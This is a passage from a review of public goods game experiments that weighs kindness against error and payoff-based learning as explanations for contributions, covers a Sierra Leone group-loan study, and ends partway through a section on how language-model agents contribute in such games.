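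Recalde and colleagues obtained a similar result by adding a private reward for contributing to an otherwise linear game, which made giving everything the best choice. People who decided quickly then gave less than those who decided slowly. Palfrey and Prisbrey also apply their noise explanation to earlier experiments by Saijo and Nakamura, in which participants often kept money even though giving it would have earned them more.

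A player who wants to come first may hold back deliberately rather than by mistake. When *m* is 1.6, as in half of the games in the 2013 black-box experiment, a player who keeps one token loses 0.6, but each of the others loses 1.6, so her payoff rises by 1 token relative to each of theirs. These games therefore show that many people don't act as a kind person who understood the payoffs would, but rivalry may be part of the reason.

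### Estimating kindness and error together

Economists can also separate the two statistically with Anderson and colleagues' model, in which people make costly errors less often. For a player who may also care about others, the probability of each contribution is proportional to

exp(*U* / *μ*)

where *U* is her own earnings plus *a* times the total earnings of the others. The number *a* measures her altruism and *μ* her tendency to make errors. With four players and an *m* of 0.4, each token she gives changes *U* by

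−0.6 + 1.2*a*

No amount of data from one game is enough to estimate both numbers, because her choices depend only on this slope divided by *μ*. For example, a selfish player whose *μ* is 6 has a slope of −0.6, and a kinder and more careful player whose *a* is 0.25 and whose *μ* is 3 has a slope of −0.3. Dividing by *μ* gives −0.1 in both cases, so the two players have the same probability of giving any particular amount, and both give 6.6 of their 20 tokens on average.

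*Private costs and public benefits* (Goeree, Holt and Laury, 2002) solved this by varying what a token returns to the giver separately from what it returns to the others. Raising the giver's own return by 1 cent raises the slope by 1, while raising the return to one other person by 1 cent raises it by only *a*. The more weakly people respond to the second change relative to the first, the smaller *a* must be. The overall strength of their responses indicates the size of *μ*.

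They had 32 students in Virginia and South Carolina make the ten decisions that Cotten and colleagues later repeated with computer programs. Players earned 5 cents for each token they kept. In pairs where each contributed token gave the other player 6 cents, increasing the contributor's own return from 2 to 4 cents raised the average contribution from 7.7 to 11.7 of 25 tokens. With the contributor's return fixed at 4 cents, increasing the other player's gain from 2 to 12 cents raised the average from 6.7 to 14.5 tokens.

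The estimates were 0.10 for *a* and 19 cents for *μ*. The first means that a typical participant would give up at most 10 cents to bring someone else a dollar. The second implies a lot of error, since each token cost the giver only 1 or 3 cents. If we set *a* to zero and keep *μ* at 19 cents, the model predicts that purely selfish players would give 8.4 tokens on average over the ten decisions, compared with the 10.4 that participants actually gave.

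Kindness alone would also produce most of the observed giving. A player with an *a* of 0.10 who never made errors would give all 25 tokens in three of the ten decisions and none in the other seven. That averages 7.5 tokens, about 72 percent of the observed giving, while error alone would produce about 80 percent. The two figures add up to far more than 100 percent, so here too the giving does not divide neatly between kindness and error.

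Individual students also differed widely. Three of the 32 gave nothing in any decision. Estimates of *a* for the others ranged from about −0.5 to 0.5, and most were positive. Goeree and colleagues also fitted the Fehr–Schmidt model and found a negative value for the dislike of being behind, as though people preferred to earn less than others, so a dislike of inequality evidently does not explain these choices.

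### Altruism or warm glow

Palfrey and Prisbrey found less support for kindness in their 1996 experiment, in which the value of a kept token changed every round. Giving was sometimes the profitable choice, so a mistake could raise or lower contributions. A selfish player who made no mistakes would have given an average of 3.15 to 3.6 of her 9 tokens across the possible token values, depending on what she did when keeping and giving paid her the same. Participants gave an average of 3.58.

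People switched from giving to keeping at exactly the selfish point in about 30 percent of cases. The other switching points were spread almost evenly above and below it, so about as many people looked spiteful as altruistic. On average, participants looked selfish in the full data. When Palfrey and Prisbrey discarded every decision in which giving was profitable, leaving the part that resembles a standard game, the same participants looked generous and contributed about as much as other researchers had reported.

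The two teams disagree about which kind of kindness remains once confusion is accounted for. Palfrey and Prisbrey's 1997 experiment pointed to warm glow, but Goeree and colleagues inferred altruism because people gave more when the others gained more.

Cotten and colleagues' results cast doubt on this inference, because people also gave more to a computer program when its supposed gain was larger. A better measure of altruism is how much more people gave to a person than to a program. In the four decisions where only the other player's gain changed, the difference was 1.1, 3.2, 2.0 and 1.5 tokens as the gain rose from 2 to 12 cents. With 53 participants these figures are rough, but they do not rise with the gain as altruism would require. They seem more consistent with the warm glow that Palfrey and Prisbrey reported, or with a norm of giving something when the recipient is a person.

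The same doubt applies to another of Goeree and colleagues' findings, that people gave more when one person received the whole benefit than when three people shared it. When each token returned 2 cents to the giver, people gave 7.7 tokens if one other player gained 6 cents per token, and 4.9 if three others gained 2 cents each. Goeree and colleagues explain this with a model in which altruism weakens as the others' earnings grow. But the instructions listed the gain per person, and a participant who responded to the larger number without considering who received it would have made the same choices.

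### When the return doubles and giving stays the same

The altruism-and-error model predicts that contributions rise with *m*, and they did in Goeree and colleagues' experiment. In groups of four, average contributions rose from 4.9 tokens in the decision equivalent to an *m* of 0.4 to 10.6 tokens in the one equivalent to 0.8, an increase of 23 percent of the endowment. But *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* found no significant increase for the same change in *m*, across two studies with 2,232 participants in total.

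The second of those studies added to each group four people who gained from the pot but could not contribute. In some versions, these people could send money to the contributors. Across three comparisons, doubling the return changed contributions by between −2.8 and +2.5 percentage points, and none of the changes were significant. In the simpler study, participants also expected each other to contribute about the same amount at both returns, and those who expected more gave more.

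The researchers argue that confusion does not explain the contributions, noting that these were not spread evenly over the possible amounts and that people's stated motives matched their choices. Those who said they wanted to increase everyone's welfare gave about 24 points more than others. These findings rule out purely random choice, but people could still have misread the game in the same way. Someone who thinks giving is profitable as long as everyone joins in could sincerely report the same motive.

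The more altruistic people are, the worse the result fits the model. Suppose they give 45 percent of their endowment when *m* is 0.4, which is typical of the study. Doubling *m* changes the slope from −0.6 + 1.2*a* to −0.2 + 2.4*a*. With *μ* set to produce the initial 45 percent, contributions should rise to about 48 percent for selfish players, 50 percent for those with an *a* of 0.10 and 57 percent for those with an *a* of 0.25. In the simpler study, the upper end of the confidence interval was a rise of only 5 points when the endowment stayed the same. The data are therefore compatible with error alone, only just compatible with the altruism that Goeree and colleagues estimated, and hard to reconcile with much more altruism.

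The two experiments also differed in what participants could compare. Goeree and colleagues gave each student all ten decisions on one handout, and most students changed at least one answer before handing it in. The participants in 2024 saw only one return. People may notice the price of giving only when they can compare it with another price. Seeing ten versions together may also lead people to think their answers should differ, as may seeing 21 rows in a contribution table. If so, some of the altruism in the 2002 estimates came from the layout of the task.

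## Why contributions fall over repeated rounds

Both sides attribute the fall in contributions to learning. Defenders of kindness think that generous people learn how little others give and then give less, while Burton-Chellew and West think that self-interested people learn what giving costs them.

### Two rules that predict the same fall

Each account implies a rule for choosing the next contribution. A conditional cooperator compares what the others gave with what she expected from them. She lowers her own contribution if they gave less and raises it if they gave more. A payoff-based learner ignores what the others gave and compares her latest earnings with those from the previous round. If her earnings rose after she changed her contribution, she changes it again in the same direction. If they fell, she reverses the change.

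Suppose that a conditional cooperator and a learner each change their contributions by 2 tokens at a time in the game with four players, 20 tokens each and an *m* of 0.4. The conditional cooperator expects the others to give as much as she does. After round one, the learner has no earlier round to compare it with, so she starts by trying a smaller contribution.

| Round | Own contribution | Others' total | Others' average | Own earnings | Conditional cooperator's next contribution | Payoff-based learner's next contribution |
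|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 21 | 7.0 | 21.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 6.7 | 22.0 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 19 | 6.3 | 22.8 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 27 | 9.0 | 27.2 | 8 | 4 |

In the first three rounds, the conditional cooperator gives more than the others' average, so she keeps cutting her contribution. The learner also keeps cutting, because each cut saves her 1.2 tokens, while the small fall in the others' total contribution costs her only 0.4. An experimenter who sees a player give 12, 10, 8 and then 6 tokens cannot tell which rule she is following.

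In round four the others give more. The conditional cooperator raises her contribution to 8 in response. The learner sees her earnings rise, attributes the increase to her own last cut, and lowers her contribution to 4.

The rules would also lead to different contributions if the others' total had dropped to 12 in round four. Her earnings would then have been 21.2, lower than in round three. The conditional cooperator would cut her contribution to 4, but the learner would blame her last cut for the drop in earnings and go back up to 8, which would lose her money. The learner makes this mistake because she attributes every change in her earnings to her own choice, although the others' contributions often affect them more.

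People may also follow rules between these two. Andreoni (1988), in *Why Free Ride?*, imagines players who compare their earnings with what they expected to earn. Those who did better than expected repeat their contribution, and those who did worse halve theirs. The cuts disappoint players who had been satisfied, so they cut too, and contributions keep falling. Such a player may be thinking only about her own money, yet she reacts to low contributions much as a conditional cooperator does. Evidence that people respond to each other is therefore not enough to show that they care about fairness.

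### The surprise restart

Andreoni wanted to know whether learning about the payoffs explains the decline. He had 70 students at the University of Michigan play ten rounds in groups of five, with 50 tokens each and an *m* of 0.5. Thirty stayed in fixed groups (partners) and 40 changed groups after every round (strangers). He ran the experiment twice, and the second time he surprised the 15 partners and 20 strangers after round ten by announcing that they had finished early and would play another ten rounds. He stopped after three of these because his budget covered no more.

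After the announcement, the partners' average contribution in round 11 was only 0.2 tokens below that of round one, and six of the 15 gave exactly what they had given in round one. The partners' average also stayed close to the levels of the first three rounds. The strangers' average rose from 9.9 tokens to 14.5, then fell to 5.3 two rounds later. If people had cut their contributions because they had learned what giving costs, the announcement should have had no effect. Andreoni concluded that most participants had probably understood the incentives from the start.

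The restart, however, is a problem for both simple rules. A payoff-based learner has no new earnings to respond to until she has played round 11. A conditional cooperator who bases her expectations on earlier rounds has no reason to expect the others to contribute more. Each side needs a further assumption, perhaps that the announcement makes conditional cooperators hopeful again, or that confused players think a new series may work differently.

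Selfish partners also have a reason to give again, because they have another ten rounds in which an early contribution could encourage the others. Andreoni rejected this explanation because strangers, who have little use for such a strategy, gave more than partners in each of the first ten rounds, 20.7 tokens on average against 16.6. Zelmer's pooled data later showed partners giving more than strangers, so Andreoni's reason now looks weak. Only three groups of partners restarted, so a few people could account for much of the return to the old level.

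Long experience does not seem to remove the effect. Andreoni cites an experiment by Selten and Stoecker in which people played 25 series of a prisoner's dilemma, each lasting ten rounds with a new partner. Cooperation still revived at the start of each series. People with that much practice probably understood the payoffs, but selfish players could gain by cooperating early with each new partner.

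*The restart effect in social dilemmas shows humans are self-interested not altruistic* (2022) separates these explanations better. It reproduces the restart effect and reports that it disappears when nobody can see anyone's cooperation, and so players can't influence their group members. But the effect still occurs when people know they are playing with computer programs that replicate human decisions. The paper attributes the effect to a mixture of self-interest and false beliefs about the payoffs.

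The disappearance of the restart effect is strong evidence that altruism and warm glow don't cause it, because a contribution helps the others just as much when they can't see it. It is weaker evidence against conditional cooperation, because someone who knows that contributions are invisible may expect the others not to give more after the restart, and so give little herself.

The result with programs is harder for the kindness side to explain, unless people treat programs like other people out of habit. It is also hard to explain as a clever selfish strategy, since setting an example can't influence programs that replicate decisions someone else has made. A player who mistakes the game for a stag hunt could produce both results. She thinks giving earns her more once everyone joins in, so she tries to encourage the others to give when they can see what she does. She may do the same with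 programs without considering whether they can respond.

### Giving a little less than the others

Fischbacher and Gächter measured both parts of the conditional cooperator's rule. Besides filling in contribution tables, their participants guessed in each of ten rounds what the other three would give on average, and they earned a little extra for accurate guesses. On average, their expectations followed the equation

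new expectation = 0.415 × others' last average + 0.569 × last expectation + 0.118

so that someone who had expected 10 tokens and saw 6 would expect about 8.3 the next time. What people then gave usually lay between the entry in their table for that expectation and the expectation itself.

The researchers used these estimates to simulate the experiment. When every simulated player contributed what she expected others to contribute, contributions stayed close to their starting level of 8 tokens, so expectations did not fall on their own. When the players used the participants' real tables, contributions fell, closely following the decline in the experiment. Giving every player the same average table made little difference until the last few rounds.

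Contributions can therefore keep falling even without any free riders. If everyone gives 80 percent of what the others gave in the previous round, a group that starts at 8 tokens gives 6.4 in round two, 5.1 in round three and about 1 by round ten. Neugebauer, Perote and colleagues (2009), in *Selfish-biased conditional cooperation*, also asked people for their expectations during a repeated game, varied the feedback they received, and reached the same conclusion about the cause of the decline.

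But Fischbacher and Gächter take the contribution tables as given in their simulations. Players who mistake the game for a stag hunt, and who give slightly less than they expect from the others to be safe, would make contributions fall just as fast. Fischbacher and Gächter explain well how partial matching drives contributions down, but their simulations can't show whether people match out of fairness or because they misunderstand the game.

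About half of the participants filled in their tables after the ten rounds, and these tables looked much like those of people who had not yet played. Eighteen people wrote only zeros after playing, compared with 14 of those who filled in the table first. This small gap is some evidence that ten rounds did not teach many participants that contributing zero always earns the most. A defender of payoff-based learning can reply that people may learn that contributing less has earned them more so far without learning a general rule, so they would still not know what to write in the row where the others average 15 tokens.

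The tables also predicted contributions better as the game went on. Among the 90 percent of participants whose tables Fischbacher and Gächter could classify, the weight on the table entry rose from 0.39 in the first five rounds to 0.61 in the last five, while the weight on the expectation fell from 0.58 to 0.38. Most people's tables specified giving less than others gave, so at first they contributed more than their own tables specified. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that people were trying to encourage cooperation in the whole session. Participants may also have needed a few rounds to work out what they wanted to do.

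### Asking for the table in every round

Fischbacher and Gächter's explanation assumes that people's willingness to match stays the same and only their expectations change. Each participant filled in the paid table only once, so the two researchers could not see whether anyone's answers changed. *The stability of conditional cooperation* tested the assumption by asking for conditional choices in all ten rounds.

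The 134 participants in Trento played a two-person game with a new partner each round. Each player had 100 tokens and could transfer 0, 50 or 100 of them to the other, who received three times that amount. Before learning who would move first, participants stated how much they would transfer as the first player, and how much they would transfer as the second player in response to each possible first transfer. The second player always earns the most by transferring nothing.

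About two thirds of the participants began as conditional cooperators, but many did not stay that way:

| Strategy in round one | Share who mostly used the same strategy in the last five rounds |
|---|---|
| Always send nothing | 77% |
| Match the first player exactly | 30% |
| Match in part | 49% |

Most of the change came from participants who had exactly matched what others sent and then switched to sending nothing. Hardly anyone switched the other way. Conditional strategies became less common with each round even after the researchers accounted for what participants expected of one another, so falling expectations don't fully explain the decline.

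Contributions may fall because of a deeper kind of reciprocity, in which a person is willing to match cooperation until she learns that many others would not, and then stops on principle. The researchers tested this by showing some first players their partner's full set of conditional answers. These participants did not abandon conditional cooperation any faster than the rest, which suggests that they were learning about their own earnings instead. The researchers also acknowledge that some play may have been strategic, because people in the same session could meet again.

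These participants had answered all the control questions correctly and practised for four rounds against a computer. Yet the people whose first answers looked most like pure reciprocity were among the most likely to abandon it. An experimenter checking for confusion in round one would probably have looked for erratic answers and missed these people. This fits the idea that people start with a consistent but mistaken understanding of the game. However, being asked the same question ten times may also make people doubt their first answer.

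### When earnings hide the cost of giving

If people learn from their earnings, they should learn more slowly in games where their own choice has little effect on what they earn. Burton-Chellew and West built a test on this idea. They define a player's influence as

|1 − *m*| / (|1 − *m*| + *m* × (*n* − 1))

where *n* is the size of the group. The top of the fraction is the most that her own choice can change her earnings, as a share of her endowment. The bottom adds the most that the other members can contribute to her earnings. With 20 tokens each, the figures are:

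| Group size | *m* | Most her own choice can change her earnings | Most the others can add to her earnings | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 12 tokens | 16 tokens | 43% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 12 tokens | 24 tokens | 33% |
| 12 | 0.4 | 12 tokens | 88 tokens | 12% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 4 tokens | 32 tokens | 11% |

Burton-Chellew and West first ran three of these games as black boxes, with 216 participants. In the game with an influence of 43 percent, contributions fell from 46 to 15 percent of the endowment over 16 rounds. In the other two games, contributions ended slightly above 50 percent. When asked what the experiment was about, 123 participants mentioned risk, gambling or investing, and at most five mentioned anything social.

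When Burton-Chellew and West later extended the two difficult games to 40 rounds, contributions did not fall at a significantly different rate than in the short games, so 16 rounds may have been too few to reveal the learning.

Bayer and colleagues instead conclude from their own experiment with hidden rules that simple learning cannot produce the pattern of contributions that researchers usually attribute to conditional cooperators. Burton-Chellew and West could reply that people who have read the rules have a head start in working out what their earnings mean. This is plausible, but it means that trial and error alone does not explain the ordinary decline in Bayer's experiment. Participants must also have been reasoning about the rules or reacting to each other.

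Burton-Chellew and West then analyzed the 237 published games, which covered 47 combinations of group size and *m*. Contributions fell faster where players had more influence. Influence mattered less when players could see their group members' earnings, as one would expect if people can learn from others that low contributors earn more.

The researchers compared this explanation with several based on kindness. In one, players care about differences in contributions or earnings, and in another they are more patient with free riders when contributions do more good. The researchers also tried 14 statistical models that combined group size, *m* and the round in every way they could, but none performed better than their own model.

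However, they assumed that the proportions of conditional cooperators and free riders do not depend on *m* or the group size. They argue that the idea of stable social types would otherwise mean very little. But in Fehr and Schmidt's model, people have stable preferences and still behave differently when *m* changes. When *m* is higher, more of them should match what others contribute, so contributions should fall more slowly. An altruist should also keep contributing for longer in a large group, where her tokens help more people.

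The kindness and learning explanations both predict that contributions fall more slowly in larger groups and at higher returns. Burton-Chellew and West's case depends on how closely each formula fits the data, which is weaker evidence than a successful prediction that only one explanation makes. They also had only averages from published experiments, and the researchers who ran those experiments may have chosen larger groups or higher returns for reasons related to other features of the design.

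They found more distinctive evidence in ten games with an *m* above 1, where giving everything earns the most for both the player and the group. The 255 participants began by giving 66 percent on average. Contributions then rose towards 100 percent faster where players had more influence, although the changes were small. Disappointment with other people's stinginess cannot explain this rise.

### Separating the two kinds of feedback

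In an ordinary experiment, participants learn what the others gave and what they themselves earned at the same time, so either piece of information could cause the decline. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* reports an experiment that separated them. Its 616 participants in Lausanne played nine rounds in fixed groups of four, with 20 tokens each and an *m* of 0.4. Everyone read the same rules, but the groups received different feedback:

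| Feedback after each round | Groups | Fall in contributions per round | Groups in which giving fell significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | About 1.0 points | 24% |
| Others' contributions | 53 | 1.9 points | 36% |
| Own earnings | 40 | 3.6 points | 70% |
| Both | 40 | About 3.4 points | 65% |

Contributions fell from 49 to 18 percent when people saw only their own earnings, and from 47 to 29 percent when they saw only the others' contributions. Anyone who understands the rules can work out the others' total contribution from their own earnings, so the people who saw only earnings could also have been responding to others' low contributions. Comparing the second and fourth rows avoids this problem. Anyone who knows the rules and the group's contributions can already calculate their own earnings, yet contributions fell about 1.5 points a round faster when the screen showed earnings.

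This is better evidence of learning than the faster decline in the 2013 experiment, because players here saw only their own earnings. In 2013 they saw everyone's and may have disliked being behind. Seeing their own earnings may still make people think more about money, including those who already knew what giving cost them. *Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation* (Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea, 2017) likewise found that information about people's own payoffs reduced cooperation in the long run, though in a different and more competitive game.

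The Lausanne researchers call the effect of seeing others' contributions negligible. They estimate that contributions fell 0.9 points a round faster when participants saw what others gave than when they got no feedback, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.2 points faster to about 0.5 points slower. An effect of 2.2 points would be larger than the effect of adding earnings to the display. With only 21 groups in the condition without feedback, the experiment can't rule out a substantial reaction to other people's contributions.

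Participants also played one round with computer programs before the main game and another afterwards. They contributed 41 percent of their tokens in the first of these rounds and between 27 and 35 percent in the second, depending on the feedback they had received during the main game. Those who had been shown their earnings reduced their contributions the most. Disappointment with other people is no reason to contribute less when playing with programs that contribute at random, so participants must have learned something about the game itself. Even those who had received no feedback contributed about 9 percentage points less, perhaps because they had had time to reread the instructions.

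But giving to programs fell by 6 to 14 points, only about half as much as giving to people, which fell by 13 to 28 points. Some of the difference may be strategic, since a selfish player in a fixed group has no reason to give in the last round, and some may reflect people's reactions to one another. Learning that carries over to programs therefore accounts for much of the decline, but probably not all of it.

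When the researchers asked 568 of the participants about their motives, 54 percent chose making as much money as possible for themselves, 28 percent chose avoiding unequal outcomes, and 12 percent chose helping the group. They answered after nine rounds in which most groups had cut their contributions, so some may have described the motive they ended with rather than the one they started with.

The players' individual decisions in the 2013 experiment also suggest that people respond to their earnings. Burton-Chellew and West summarise two later analyses they did with Nax, including the 2015 paper on payoff-based learning. They report that the analyses found such learning in the black box and in both versions where players knew the rules.

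### Five years of group loans

Laboratory games last an hour or two, so participants have little time to grow tired of cooperating. Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, followed small-business owners in Sierra Leone who faced the same problem every month for up to five years. They borrowed from a lender in groups of about five. If a group doesn't repay in full, none of its members can borrow from the lender again, so each member would like the others to cover part of her share.

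The data include 47,931 payments by 1,589 groups. Repayment started high in each loan and then declined from month to month. When a group took out its next loan, the share of its scheduled payment that it paid on time rose by 4.2 percentage points on average, then began to fall again. The decline got faster with each new loan. The lender refused further loans to many groups that had paid badly, but the 197 groups that received five loans showed the same pattern of decline and recovery.

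Learning about the payoffs is unlikely to explain the fall. Members had the consequences explained to them before every loan, and groups that had repaid several loans could still fail years later. A new loan on the same terms also made borrowers pay more, which would be unexpected if they had cut their payments because they finally understood the incentives.

Conditional cooperation fits somewhat better, but not completely. In 56 hours of interviews with borrowers and staff, Sabin and colleagues found that some members became less willing to pay when others shirked. In 91 percent of the groups they interviewed, at least one member had at some point paid less than her share. Yet defections escalated in only 9 percent of groups, and every member ended up defecting in 3 percent. Members often covered for those who failed to pay, whereas conditional cooperators would have reduced their own payments.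 Cooperation would have collapsed much more often in a laboratory group of imperfect conditional cooperators.

Sabin and colleagues argue instead that motivation and effort wear out. Borrowers described group members as "relaxed", "lethargic" and "tired of paying". Before each new loan, the lender's staff reminded members of their responsibilities, which seems to have revived their efforts for a while. Such fatigue might also contribute to the small decline in Lausanne among people who received no feedback, though it had little time to develop over nine rounds.

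Unlike Andreoni's announcement, a new loan also comes with money. Borrowers have cash when the loan arrives and may have less several months later. Sabin and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this explains the pattern. Payments often rose again in the last months of a loan, and the researchers found similar declines when they measured how promptly a group paid any amount at all. But a group short of cash may put off even a small payment, so this second measure only partly addresses the problem.

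The loans also differ from the linear public goods game in that a member who cares only about herself can still gain from paying, if her payment saves the group's credit. Her situation is close to the stag hunt that many laboratory participants imagine they are playing, so the borrowers' early payments are not evidence of kindness.

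## How language-model agents behave in public goods games

Researchers now also run public goods games with language models, programs that generate text in reply to a written prompt. The prompt gives the rules and the results so far, the model generates a contribution, and the experimenters' software calculates the payoffs and writes the next prompt. Nobody pays the model, so its earnings are only numbers in the text.

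A model, like a student, may contribute because it has a stable tendency to help others at a cost to itself, or because it misunderstands what contributing costs. A model counts as understanding the payoffs here if it answers questions about them correctly and consistently. Two other explanations matter more for models than for students. Models' training text includes long discussions of these games, so they may reproduce a textbook solution. Developers also train models to follow instructions, so a word or two in the prompt may determine how much they contribute.

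### Whether reasoning makes models free ride

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary models with reasoning models, which generate a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds, and each copy received 20 tokens per round. At the start of every round, each copy joined either a group with sanctions or a group without them. Members of the group with sanctions received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding and punishing each other after seeing the contributions. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on a punishment took away 3.

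| Model | Type | Runs | Average contribution | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Ordinary | 5 | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary | 5 | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 5 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 5 | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 1 | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 5 | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 5 | 9.3 | 7% |
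| o1-preview | Reasoning | 1 | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5 | 5.4 | 69% |

Every ordinary model gave more than every reasoning model. People averaged 18.3 tokens in the experiment that inspired this one. But the table doesn't show that reasoning itself reduces contributions. The three versions of o3-mini differ only in how much they reason, and their average contribution rose with reasoning effort. Most of the free riding came from o1-mini and from single runs of two other models. The seven copies in a run react to each other, so even five runs provide only five independent results.

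A later study, Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), allows closer comparisons between models with and without reasoning. It tested 25 models on 38 games, ten of which Affonso classes as cooperation games. In those ten, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 percent of the time without extended reasoning and 39.3 percent with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 percent of the time without it and 26.5 percent with it. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated slightly more than its ordinary model V3, at 36.6 percent against 31.0 percent. If reasoning generally led to free riding, the differences within these pairs should be larger and all in the same direction.

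### When contributing pays

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues multiply each group's contributions by 1.6 and divide the result among its members, so *m* depends on how many copies join the group. With all seven copies in one group, *m* is about 0.23. With two it is 0.8, and a copy alone in its group gets back 1.6 tokens for each one it contributes. As the researchers note, giving nothing earns the most only if the multiplier is smaller than the number of members, and a group of one doesn't meet that condition.

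Sanctions can also make contributing profitable. In a sanctioning group of seven, giving all 20 tokens costs a member about 15.4 tokens. If each of the other six members spends one token to punish a free rider, the free rider loses 18 tokens. A selfish player who expects this punishment should contribute everything, so the high contributions in the sanctioning group are weak evidence of kindness.

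The models also differed in which group they joined. Llama-3.3-70B joined the sanctioning group in almost every round, while o1-mini chose the group without sanctions 72 percent of the time. In that group, a member earns the most by giving nothing, unless they are alone. The gap in contributions partly reflects this choice.

One o1-mini agent first joined the sanctioning group and gave 10 tokens. The other copies punished it, and it finished the round with a payoff of about −10.7. In round two it moved to the other group, gave nothing, and cited the loss when it explained why it stayed there. This looks more like payoff-based learning than a fixed preference for free riding.

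### What the models wrote about their choices

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues required a written explanation with every decision, but they report no separate test of whether the models could identify the contribution that earned the most. Some of the explanations contain mistakes like those described earlier in this report. A Llama agent that gave all 20 tokens in round six said this would raise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff", although in its group of seven, each token it gave returned only 0.23 to the agent. The agent also mentioned possible rewards from other members in the same explanation, so it may still have had a selfish reason to give.

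An o1-preview agent wrote that giving 20 tokens would earn it the most "regardless of others' actions". It supported this with a calculation that was correct if it was the only member of the group. With one other member, the same 20 tokens would have returned 16.

The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the explanations by type. Among models whose cooperation grew over the rounds, 91.5 percent of the explanations for contributions included an appeal to cooperation, which the researchers interpret as a prosocial tendency. But 84.5 percent also included a claim that the choice would raise the agent's own payoff. If a student made that claim, an experimenter would suspect that the student had either misread the game or planned to profit later from other people's contributions.

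An agent's written explanations do not reliably show what produced its choice. In another round, the o1-preview agent explained why it would contribute 20 tokens and then contributed 10. Each prompt also repeated the agent's explanations from the last five rounds, which may have encouraged it to continue as before. An o3-mini agent at medium effort gave exactly 10 tokens in all 15 rounds, usually explaining that everyone had been giving 10.

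The prompts may have lowered contributions too. They included each agent's rank by earnings, and Andreoni's students gave only about half as much when they learned their rank. The prompts also described the task as a "public goods game" and included an instruction to "reason deeply about the best strategy" when choosing a group.

In one further run, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues described the game as a community project. In that run, 46 percent of o1-mini's contributions were 5 tokens or fewer, down from 69 percent. The researchers regard the model's basic behaviour as unchanged, but a drop would be expected if some of the free riding came from recognising a textbook game. The drop could also have come from the new prompt telling agents that their success depended on how well the group collaborated, or from chance, since this was a single run.

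### Returns, languages and assigned personalities

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, used a simpler game. Three copies of a model each chose between keeping 10 tokens and contributing all 10, over ten rounds. The researchers varied the number by which they multiplied the pot before dividing it by three:

| Multiplier | *m* | Cost to the contributor of giving 10 | Gain to each of the other two |
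|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.37 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| 2.0 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 2.9 | 0.97 | 0.3 | 9.7 |

They describe these payoffs correctly. The prompts included worked examples, which is more help than many human participants get. The averages cover ten runs for Mistral Large, eight for Claude 3.5 Haiku and six for GPT-4o, in both English and Vietnamese.

Contribution rates began at roughly 40 to 60 percent and fell over the rounds, much as they do with people. They were higher at higher multipliers. Kindness could again explain this, but so could error, because contributing by mistake costs only a third of a token at a multiplier of 2.9.

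The effect of language is harder to explain as kindness. Contributions generally started higher and fell more smoothly in English than in Vietnamese, even though the payoffs were the same. Huynh and colleagues suggest that English prompts may evoke fairness more strongly. The models may also have processed the rules less accurately in Vietnamese, and the researchers do not describe a comprehension test that could distinguish the two explanations.

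Instructions had an even larger effect. Some prompts gave the agents a "selfish" personality and others a "cooperative" one. With the selfish personality, Claude contributed about 2 percent of the time, Mistral about 1 percent and GPT-4o never. Agents with the cooperative personality contributed much more. Because the models followed these instructions, the overall averages depend heavily on how many agents received each personality, and we can learn little from them about what a model would do without one.

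### Multiplying every payoff by the same number

Huynh and colleagues also ran a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which they multiplied every payoff by 0.1, 1 or 10. This should not change the choices of a player who understands the game, whether that player is selfish, altruistic or averse to inequality in the way Fehr and Schmidt describe. If payoffs of 0, 2, 6 and 10 become 0, 20, 60 and 100, the better option stays the same, and so does the ratio between what a player gives up and what the other player gains.

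The choices changed anyway. GPT-4o defected more when the numbers were small, Mistral Large defected more when they were large, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no consistent pattern. Affonso cites a 2026 paper, *More at stake*, as further evidence that cooperation in language models varies with the stakes.

One possible explanation comes from Anderson and colleagues' error model, in which multiplying every payoff by 10 has the same effect as dividing the player's tendency to err by 10. Larger payoffs therefore make the player more likely to choose what it already favours. GPT-4o would then lean towards cooperation and Mistral towards defection. But language models receive no real payoff at any scale, so the size of the payoffs may matter only because 0.6 and 60 look different in a prompt. Huynh and colleagues suspect that Claude misread the smallest payoffs in Vietnamese and chose the larger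 penalties instead of avoiding them.

The researchers describe the payoffs inconsistently, which makes the result less certain. If both players choose option A, they get 6 each, and if both choose B, they get 2 each. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 0 and the other gets 10. The researchers call A defection. That is right if the numbers are penalties, as in their results, because A then gives a player a smaller penalty whatever the other does. But in the methods section they describe the numbers as gains, which would make A the cooperative choice.

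The printed table for the smallest payoffs also swaps the 0 and the 1.0. The swap removes the dilemma, because the option that is better for each player is then also better for both. This may be only a misprint, but if the prompts contained it too, the incentives at the smallest scale were different and a change in behaviour would be unsurprising.

### One cooperation rate from ten games

Affonso reports much larger differences between models. These are some of the rates for the ten cooperation games combined:

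| Model | Cooperation rate | Games played | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 72 | Programs only |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 61 | Programs only |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | 439 | Models and programs |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% | 80 | Programs only |
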